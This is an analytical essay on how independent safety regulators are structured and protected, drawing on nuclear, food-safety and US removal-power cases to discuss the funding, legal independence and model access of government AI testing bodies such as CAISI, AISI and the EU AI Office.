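On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power. Three reactors melted down, and the number of evacuees peaked at about 160,000. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed its own commission of ten outsiders, who held 900 hours of hearings. They concluded that the relationship between the safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

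The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but that the agency had not made TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked power companies to help write the justification for not preparing for a long blackout. The companies had also lobbied through their trade association to weaken or delay new rules. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, because the industry pushed for weak rules and got them.

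The Diet commission also had a legal right to demand evidence. A private inquiry that a think tank started in 2011 could not get TEPCO's cooperation or interview the plant's manager. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up to that inquiry, acknowledges that it had to rely on public information about what happened at the site.

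#### The regulator that replaced it

In September 2012, Japan moved nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, but ministers do not direct its safety decisions. The law generally forbids NRA staff to return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that the prospect of a job there does not influence their work.

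Every existing reactor had to pass the NRA's tougher 2013 standards before restarting. Some of the authority's decisions have been very expensive for power companies. It refused to extend a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, so two reactors at the Sendai plant that it had already allowed to restart had to shut down in 2020. In November 2024, it refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first such refusal under the new standards.

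Power companies and politicians who favour nuclear energy complain that the NRA is too slow. The owner of the Tomari 3 reactor applied for approval in July 2013 and got it in July 2025. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. In the meantime, the country burned more imported gas and coal, which also harm people.

The authority is responsible for only part of the delay. Tsuruga's owner had rewritten geological data in its application, which interrupted the review. After the NRA approves a reactor, the company normally seeks local governments' agreement, and a court can still stop the reactor, as the Hiroshima High Court did with one at the Ikata plant.

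The government has also taken some power back. In 2023 it moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the NRA's safety law to a law that METI administers. Four of the five commissioners accepted the change. The fifth, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against it at a public meeting, arguing that no new scientific finding justified it. The public therefore learned that the authority was divided, whereas a disagreement inside the old agency might never have become known.

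### BSE and the ministry for farmers and food

Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for keeping both farming prosperous and food safe. In November 1986, its vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Cattle were catching it from feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. In December, a scientist at the ministry's laboratory marked a note about the disease confidential because of its possible consequences for exports and human health.

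The ministry banned the feed in 1988, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain, from human food. Ministers kept telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people as a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal. More than 170 people in Britain have died of it.

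An inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied and that, contrary to what many people had expected, the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. Officials honestly believed the risk to people was remote, and were so anxious to avoid a panic that they reassured the public too much.

The inquiry did criticise how the ministry handled information. In the first half of 1987, the state veterinary service stopped its staff from publicising the disease, which made it harder to learn how far the disease had spread. The ministry did not ask the health department for advice until March 1988. Later, officials often repeated an expert committee's view that the risk to people was remote, but left out its warning that the consequences would be extremely serious if that view was wrong.

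These findings weaken the simplest argument for separation, that a promoting department will knowingly hide dangers. But officials have trouble noticing how their job affects what they find believable. People who spend most of their time with farmers and exporters will see clearly what a scare would cost, and they may ask fewer questions about a reassuring estimate. The inquiry could not learn from their letters what the same people would have believed in a different department.

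Tony Blair separated the two jobs by creating the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry reported. As opposition leader, he had asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design a food agency. The FSA's main legal objective is to protect public health and consumers' other interests in food. A board runs it, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers instead of agriculture ministers. It can publish the advice it gives to ministers, so they cannot easily hide a warning they reject.

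The FSA has not always recommended stricter rules. In 2003 it advised ministers to replace a ban on eating older cattle with a system of testing, and they did so in 2005. An independent body may find it easier to relax a rule, because fewer people will suspect it of favouring farmers.

The Food Standards Agency's independence did not stop ministers from taking away some of its responsibilities. In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England to the health department and most food labelling to the department that had replaced the agriculture ministry. After inspectors found horse meat in products sold as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office reported that the split had caused confusion about who was responsible.

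### Did separation make people safer?

Each of the three splits followed a disaster or scandal, and the resulting public alarm might have improved safety even without a new body. BSE is the clearest example. Cases in British cattle fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to about 2,300 in 1999, before the FSA opened, mostly because of feed bans that the agriculture ministry itself had imposed. The FSA may still have made food safer in other ways.

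American nuclear regulation gives separation only a little more support. The AEC tightened its radiation limits under public pressure while it was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the NRC made its biggest safety reforms because of Three Mile Island. Without that accident, the independent commission might have kept its old assumptions for many more years.

Japan's record since 2012 is hard to judge by counting accidents. Suppose a badly regulated reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Ten such reactors would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A decade without a meltdown is therefore very weak evidence that the new regulator is better than the old one.

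The NRA's decisions are better evidence, especially those it made after public alarm had faded. By 2023 the Japanese government wanted more restarts, and an Asahi Shimbun poll found a majority in favour of them for the first time since the accident. The NRA still refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart the following year. A safety agency inside METI might also have refused, but its head would have had to go against a minister whose own policy was to restart reactors.

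Judging by these cases, separation probably makes it easier for officials to refuse a company or publish bad news when the government wants growth. It does not itself produce good science, and there is little direct evidence that it has saved lives. It can also make a regulator too cautious, because the people who benefit from approvals are another body's responsibility.

### AI monitors and the departments that promote AI

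Most public AI monitors would fail the nuclear convention's test, since CAISI, AISI and the Canadian and Australian institutes are all in departments that also promote industry or the use of AI. Japan's institute comes under METI, the ministry that housed the country's failed nuclear safety agency. The European AI Office most resembles the AEC, because it both promotes innovation and enforces the law.

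The test is less demanding for a body that only reports what it finds. CAISI and AISI are more like the ACRS in 1956, which could advise the AEC but not make it publish the advice. A law like the one Congress passed in 1957 would require governments to publish these monitors' reports, except for dangerous details, even if the monitors stayed in their current departments.

Alternatively, a government could move its tester to a department responsible for health or national security. This would separate testing from promotion, and the tester could keep its access to secrets, but it would not be independent of ministers. The move would be a real improvement if the pressure on the tester came mainly from an industry minister.

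But the pressure may come from higher up. The president, not the Department of Energy, ordered the NRC to facilitate nuclear power. The British prime minister's AI Taskforce and the White House's growing role in CAISI could bring similar pressure. Moving a monitor to another department would give it little protection from a president or prime minister who wanted a launch to go ahead, because that department's head would answer to the same person.

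## Appointment, removal and the legal limits on independence

A legislature that wants a monitor to stand up to a president or prime minister usually limits that leader's power to choose and dismiss the monitor's head. The threat of dismissal can change a report even if nobody is dismissed. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that an official who could lose the job over any alleged misstep would keep that in mind when deciding what to say.

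A fixed term helps a director stay in office after angering a minister. On a board, staggering the terms so that they expire in different years stops a new government from replacing everyone at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. A president who waited for those terms to end would fill about three seats in four years. No more than three commissioners can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Party balance gives somebody on the board a reason to publish a dissent, though it doesn't make the board neutral.

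Legislators can also demand a say in appointments. The US Senate confirms FTC commissioners, and in Britain a parliamentary committee can veto the Chancellor's choice to lead the official budget forecaster. A veto encourages a government to pick somebody its opponents can accept, but it does not protect that person from being dismissed later. A for-cause removal rule offers that protection by requiring the government to give a reason that a court can check.

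Governments can avoid much of this by leaving an acting head in charge. In the United States, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets presidents fill many Senate-confirmed posts temporarily without a vote. An acting head whom the president can replace at any time, or who hopes to get the job permanently, has a good reason to delay an awkward report. CAISSI still had an acting head in November 2026.

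### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but impeachment is the only removal process it describes. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that the president has the power to remove them. President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents cannot execute the laws alone, so they must be able to dismiss the people who do it for them.

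Nine years later the Court made a large exception, in a case about an FTC commissioner named William Humphrey. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), wrote that Humphrey seemed to have got the job in 1925 through loyalty to the Republican Party. He also had close ties to timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. In office, he publicly called the commission "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Legal limits on dismissal can therefore also protect an official who dislikes the agency's work.

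In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted a commissioner who was friendlier to the New Deal. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of them. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC used no executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by working on competition cases.

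Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection, but the Court gradually moved away from its reasoning. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC had used some executive power even in 1935, and in 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. So even before 2026, a powerful AI agency with a single director protected in this way would probably have been unconstitutional.

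### What the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could, striking down the FTC's for-cause removal rule and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts described three of the FTC's activities as executive: making rules that have the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. More generally, he wrote, an agency uses executive power when it carries out an instruction from Congress "against private parties".

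Like supporters of government-housed monitors, Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that this requires the president to control everyone who executes the laws. He added that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the older protections depend on each other. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can undo party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and can end any fixed term early. Trump had already done both at the FTC.

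On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire Cook in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The law lets a president remove a governor "for cause", and the Court held that this entitles a governor to see the evidence and respond by a set deadline. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement. Trump may try to fire her again using a proper procedure, and judges may then have to decide whether the allegation justifies dismissal.

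The majority also explained why the Constitution allows this protection for Federal Reserve governors but not for FTC commissioners. In 1791 the first Congress created a national bank outside the president's control, and a second bank followed in 1816. The Court concluded that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court held that the Federal Reserve uses no executive power. But the majority relied on history and acknowledged that the Federal Reserve has enforcement powers.

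That makes the exception nearly useless for AI, which has no eighteenth-century precedent. Congress also could not easily avoid this limit by putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

### Does every other agency now answer to the White House?

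Gadinis (2026), a law professor, wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House and that an AI regulator "would be no exception". Gadinis is almost certainly right about the regulator, because a body that could license models or block their release would be executing the law against private companies. By the same reasoning, the president can probably dismiss members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

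*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) gives an example of direct political control. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. According to Anthropic, the order did not detail the security concern. The government may have had a good reason, but outsiders could not see its evidence and had to trust either the government or the company.

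In the days after the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI that closely followed the administration's agenda and asserted that federal law could override some state AI laws, according to Lawfare. The ruling may have had little influence on the statement, because the commission had had no Democrats for more than a year. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expected the decision to change little.

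However, Gadinis's claim goes further than the law if it is applied to all agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the president can now "likely" remove members of dozens of commissions at will, but that the long-term effect is hard to predict. The Court decided only the FTC's case, and expressly left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court and of bodies that use no executive power.

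The *Slaughter* ruling also did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official such as a department head. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect some of them from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, a federal judge reaffirmed that precedent in a case about a fired finance chief at the federal disaster agency, Lawfare reported. A federal appeals court was due in autumn 2026 to consider the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

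Congress might be able to protect the director of CAISI from dismissal without cause, even if it could not protect the head of a separate AI commission, because the director works under the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary. But the government's lawyers have argued that their reasoning covers inferior officers too. Even a protected director would have bosses whom the president could fire, and those bosses might refuse to publish the director's findings.

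### Would a monitor that only tests and publishes use executive power?

Congress could probably protect the leaders of an AI risk monitor from being fired at will by the president if companies hand over their models voluntarily and the monitor reports to Congress. In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited an earlier ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress do its own work. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it, as long as it does not "foist" them on the president. In December 2025, federal appeals judge Gregory Katsas had also suggested that *Humphrey's Executor* might still protect purely advisory bodies, such as the Commission on Civil Rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

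The answer is much less certain if the monitor can demand models. In the same opinion, Roberts described investigating and prosecuting as "quintessentially executive". A monitor that ordered a company to hand over a model, and fined it for refusing, would look a lot like the FTC. Congress might instead put the duty to hand over models in the statute and let the Justice Department sue companies that refused. The monitor would then only receive models and report on them. But a president who disliked its reports could tell the Justice Department not to sue, so even an independent monitor would depend on the president for access.

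The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes and recommends changes, shows how unsettled the law is. Trump fired three of its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one active member, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. A trial judge ruled the removals unlawful because a board that the president could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted by the National Law Review.

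The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, let the firings take effect during the appeal. It noted that Congress had placed the board in the executive branch, and treated the question as whether Congress had restricted removals at all. The court then put the appeal on hold to wait for *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Congress could avoid the same dispute over an AI monitor by writing the removal rule into the law.

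The National Transportation Safety Board does have such a rule. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order companies to make them. In May 2025 Trump fired its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, without explanation, according to Democracy Forward, which represents him. In February 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 45 to confirm his replacement (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026).

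*Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House fired another NTSB member, Todd Inman, in March 2026 over alleged alcohol misconduct. This left the board short of members while it had more than a thousand investigations open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* lists Brown's lawsuit as ongoing. Even a ruling in that case might not settle the question for AI, because the board also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences, and courts could treat that role as executive power.

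### What Congress can still use

Congress could put an AI monitor in the legislative branch, alongside the Congressional Budget Office, but it could not then give orders to companies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. This limit would have little effect on a monitor without regulatory powers.

But being in the legislative branch doesn't guarantee protection from the president. Shira Perlmutter runs the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress and advises legislators. In May 2025 Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and then Perlmutter. A judge pointed out that Perlmutter's firing came a day after she released a report on AI that Trump disagreed with, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Blocks Trump Admin’s Attempt to Remove Copyright Official*. The D.C. Circuit restored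 her in September 2025, finding that she probably does not use substantial executive power. The Supreme Court left her in office the day after *Slaughter* but did not rule on the legal questions (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026).

Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, explains why Perlmutter is still vulnerable to removal. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the head of the Copyright Office, the post Perlmutter holds. A new Librarian sympathetic to the president could lawfully replace her. The library's independence had always depended on presidents choosing not to interfere. Congress could better protect an AI monitor by appointing its head itself, as it does at the Congressional Budget Office. The monitor might then soften its reports to please the majority party in Congress,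 although different parties often control the House and Senate.

If the monitor stayed in the executive branch, Congress could still require Senate confirmation of its head. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which stop a board from acting when too few members are present, and rules that require more than a simple majority. These rules suit a regulator because they make it harder for a president's allies to use its powers alone. But they could easily backfire for a monitor, because a president could fire enough members to break the quorum, and the board could then not approve a report.

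If a five-member AI board needed four votes to approve each warning, two members could block every warning the president disliked. It would make more sense to publish every finding by default and require four votes to withhold one. Even if the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not withhold anything.

*Slaughter* does not seem to threaten procedural rules like these. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies' work. A fixed deadline for publishing test results could therefore bind even a director whom the president can dismiss at will. The president could still fire that director the day before a report was due, but the dismissal would be public.

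Congress should also plan for the possibility that a court will strike down the commission's removal protection. When the Supreme Court has struck down such protections, it has usually left the agency's powers in place. An AI law that gave a commission great power because it was independent could therefore end up giving that power to the president. Justice Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given existing agencies so much power if it had foreseen this result. In a new law, Congress could provide that certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the commission's protection.

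### "Complete independence" in Europe

European judges have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about data protection. A 1995 EU directive required national authorities to supervise the use of personal data "with complete independence". German state governments could oversee the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that independence meant freedom from those companies, and that democracy required ministers to remain responsible.

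In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the authorities had to be free of any outside influence, including the government's. The judges thought a state government might have its own reasons to tolerate a breach of the rules. It might be a company's partner in a project, want the company's data for tax or policing, or want to help a business that mattered to the local economy. Governments that buy AI systems and compete for data centres have similar interests.

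The court held that the risk of a minister interfering was enough, without proof that one had, because the risk alone could lead to what it called "prior compliance", in which officials adjust their decisions to what the government wants before anyone asks. The judges found this independence compatible with democracy because a parliament or government may still appoint the authority's leaders, the legislature may define its powers and require reports, and courts can review its decisions. In 2012 the court also ruled against Austria, whose data protection office was part of the Federal Chancellery and used staff whom the Chancellery supervised. AISI would fail the same test because it is a unit of Britain's Cabinet Office.

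*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned András Jóri, who began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. At the start of 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority and chose someone else to run it. The court accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities, but ruled that it must let the current official finish the term unless the existing rules allow dismissal. Otherwise, any government could threaten an official with a reorganisation.

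The judgment came only about five months before Jóri's term would have ended. Humphrey's estate won his back pay after he died. A court ruling can discourage the next government from breaking the rules, but it may come far too late to keep a particular director in office or save an urgent report.

These rulings interpret data protection law, so they don't automatically protect AI monitors. But EU legislators could write "complete independence" into a future AI law and expect judges to enforce it. The same words in an American law would not protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal. In Britain, Parliament could protect a monitor's head without facing a constitutional challenge like the one in Slaughter's case, but a later government with a majority could repeal the protection.

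### How researchers score independence

Political scientists score laws like these to compare countries. In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), Fabrizio Gilardi scored regulators from 0 to 1 on five groups of questions about the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each group's score is the average of its answers, and the overall score is the average of the five group scores.

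The table applies Gilardi's questions about the head to an invented American AI regulator, before and after a court strikes down its for-cause rule.

| Question about the head | Invented regulator | With for-cause removal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Seven years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Who appoints | President and Senate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grounds for dismissal | Only reasons unrelated to policy, then any reason | 0.67 | 0 |
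| Other government jobs | Forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| Reappointment | Forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| Law requires an independent person | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The score falls by only 0.11, and the overall index by about 0.02, although the president can now dismiss the director at any time. Averaging treats each protection as if it worked separately, but Sotomayor argued that the others depend on removal protection. The seven-year term still earns 0.80, for example, even though the Court explained in *Cook* that without protection from removal, an expiry date is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

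Gilardi's index also suits regulators better than monitors. It gives an agency points for having regulatory powers, so a body that only tests and publishes would score badly on that part of the index. In the United States, however, Congress may be able to protect such a body precisely because it lacks those powers.

Frequent changes of leadership can reveal that a body is less independent than its statute suggests. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central bank laws with the turnover of governors from 1950 to 1989. Argentina's legal term was four years, but governors lasted about one year on average because they customarily offered to resign when the government or finance minister changed. In developing countries, high turnover went with high inflation, while scores for legal independence predicted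 little. The legal scores were more informative in rich countries, probably because governments there usually obeyed the law.

A low turnover rate can also mislead, because a central bank governor who always obeys ministers may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and Webb later tried to isolate political dismissals by counting governors who left within six months of a change of government. A similar measure would suit AI monitors better than a simple count of departures, in which AISI's change of director in 2026 would count the same as the Commerce Department's sudden removal of Collin Burns.

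## Money, staff and access to models

In 1995 the US Congress closed its own technology adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, by ending its funding, without firing the director or repealing the law that created it. Limits on dismissal protect the person who runs a monitoring body, but that person also needs money, engineers and models to test, and other people usually control these.

### The office that Congress stopped funding

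Around 1970, American legislators had to vote on projects such as supersonic airliners and missile defence while most of the government's experts worked for the president. Congress wanted experts of its own, so in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened two years later.

A board of six senators and six representatives, with each party holding half the seats, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The board chose the director for a six-year term, and no president could choose or dismiss the director. The board also approved the OTA's studies, mostly from requests by congressional committees. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The OTA published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Its reports usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

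By the end the office had around 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the budget for the legislative branch. In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. They argued that the OTA duplicated work by other advisers, such as the Congressional Research Service, and was so slow that its studies often arrived after the vote. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it published reports questioning whether President Reagan's planned missile shield would work.

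Defenders, including some Republicans, replied that the OTA's advice saved more than the office cost. In June 1995 the House voted to fund a smaller version with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate refused, and the OTA closed that September. The 1972 act is still law, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it, but several attempts to do so have failed.

Congress also cut its committees' staff and its auditors' budget, so closing the OTA was probably not simple revenge for unwelcome findings. The auditors survived, but the OTA was small, had no powers, and gave few people outside Congress a reason to fight for it, so closing it was an easy way to keep a campaign promise. A statutory AI monitor that only publishes reports would have the same weakness.

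### Whom each kind of funding makes a monitor depend on

Yearly funding lets politicians respond quickly to a report they dislike. In 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the injury research budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the same amount the agency had spent studying gun injuries the year before. Congress also barred the agency from using its injury funding to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency largely avoided the subject for the next two decades, although the law did not forbid research on it.

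An American agency may also need the president's cooperation to spend what Congress has given it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. In Britain, a public body usually negotiates its budget with its sponsoring department, which negotiates with the Treasury.

A funding settlement lasting several years makes it harder to punish a monitor for a single report, but it can work poorly in a field whose costs change quickly. Suppose the cost of testing a model rises by 30% a year. A fixed annual budget that pays for 100 tests in the first year will pay for only 35 in the fifth. The monitor would have to test fewer models or ask for more money early, which would lose it much of the settlement's protection.

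A body can gain more freedom by charging fees to the companies it regulates, but only if it can keep and spend the money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs through such fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The fees therefore save taxpayers money but leave the commission just as dependent on legislators.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has more formal protection, because it can draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, without waiting for Congress to vote each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. A guaranteed source of money is therefore of little use to a monitor if the president can choose a director who won't ask for it. Congress can also reduce the money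 available, as it did that July when it cut the bureau's limit by nearly half.

| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Main danger for an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, usually starting from the government's proposal | A cut can quickly follow an unwelcome report |
| Multi-year settlement | The same people, every few years | Testing costs outgrow the money, or the settlement expires under a hostile government |
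| Fees that the legislature must release | The legislature | Companies pay, but politicians can still cut the budget |
| Fees that the monitor sets and keeps, within a legal limit | The monitor | A few large companies provide most of the income |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that critiqued Britain's AI testing in *Safety first?* (2024), put the cost of running an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year. It expected regulating AI to cost even more because of the computing power and skills required, and suggested that industry fees might become necessary. A monitor without regulatory powers would need less money but would still have to pay for computing and staff.

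### Hiring people whom AI companies also want

Britain's AI minister told Parliament that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A sense of public duty and the chance to study models before anyone else outside the AI companies help AISI compete with those companies' pay. If it lost access to new models, it might soon lose some staff too.

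With some exceptions, US civil servants on the general pay scale could earn no more than about $197,000 in 2026, while senior researchers at AI companies can earn millions. Congress has let federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, which are higher, and could do the same for an AI monitor.

Independence would not automatically free a monitoring body from government pay rules. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is an independent statutory body, but its staff are civil servants. Many public bodies outside the civil service also need ministers' approval for very high salaries. AISI's salaries of up to £145,000 show that a government can make exceptions to its pay rules for a unit inside a department. The law on pay therefore matters more for recruitment than whether the monitor is independent or part of a department.

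A president can also stop an agency from hiring. Trump's hiring freeze in January 2025 covered executive agencies regardless of how they were funded, with exemptions for areas such as national security. An American monitor would need its own hiring power in law, and might still have to defend it in court.

Security clearance limits recruitment further. In the United States, normally only citizens can get clearance, which excludes many AI researchers, and the checks can take months. A monitor could reduce this problem by requiring clearance only for staff who work on weapons or see intelligence, and letting uncleared staff study how models treat ordinary users.

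Many of the best candidates will come from AI companies and may want to go back. A permanent ban on going back, similar to Japan's rule for nuclear safety staff, would make testers more independent, but many engineers would probably refuse the job. A monitor could instead make recruits sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a few years, and make them wait before joining a company they had tested. Some candidates would still turn the job down because of these rules. A small monitor might also have to keep the only person who understood a model well enough to test it away from that model, because that person had helped build it.

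### Who can make a company hand over a model?

#### The European Commission

The European Commission has had the legal right to evaluate general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the AI Act, its AI Office can test the model. The Office can also test one of the most powerful models to investigate a risk to the whole Union, particularly after the scientific panel sends it a qualified alert.

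The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline when it asks for access to a model. It can ask to use the model through a programming interface (a connection for sending the model questions automatically) or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to examine the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

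But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It does not give the AI Office the right to test every new model before launch, and a company could avoid much of the law by keeping its best model out of Europe. Models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

#### The United States and China

No American law gives CAISI a right to test a company's model. Biden's 2023 executive order used emergency powers over industry to make developers report the results of their own safety tests, but Trump revoked it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let state testers demand access to a model.

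Companies give the government access to their models voluntarily under Trump's June 2026 executive order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if the NSA's director judges a model powerful enough at cyberattacks, the government asks a participating company for up to 30 days' access before the company releases the model to selected partners.

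American companies may find it hard to refuse the government access to their models. Lutnick's order to Anthropic, which led it to withdraw its newest models, showed how badly the government could hurt a company by other means. That power gives the White House far more influence over access than CAISSI has, and an independent American monitor would not have that influence.

China already requires most companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content. A legal power to test models can be used for censorship as well as safety, which is a good reason to list the permitted tests in the law.

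#### Britain

AISI has relied on developers' promises for access to models since it opened. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed in 2023 to give it models before release. By May 2024 three of the four major developers had failed to do so for their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Similar reports worried the House of Commons technology committee, according to Computer Weekly. Labour, which won power soon afterwards, promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. AISI still had no statute in November 2026.

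AISI lost 17 days of access to models because of the White House's September request to withhold them, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That is more than half the testing time if a developer allows a month before launch. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked to keep AISI's access through talks with the companies and the US government, including at the United Nations and at a gathering the King held for AI developers in Scotland. By 12 October AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models.

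This episode supports keeping a monitor close to government. The director of an independent body could not easily have arranged such talks, though a minister could still negotiate on its behalf. The episode also shows how fragile the arrangement is, since AISI regained access only because another government changed its mind.

Ministers then moved towards legal powers, tabling a new clause on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose narrowly, as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations would supply the detail after consultation with industry.

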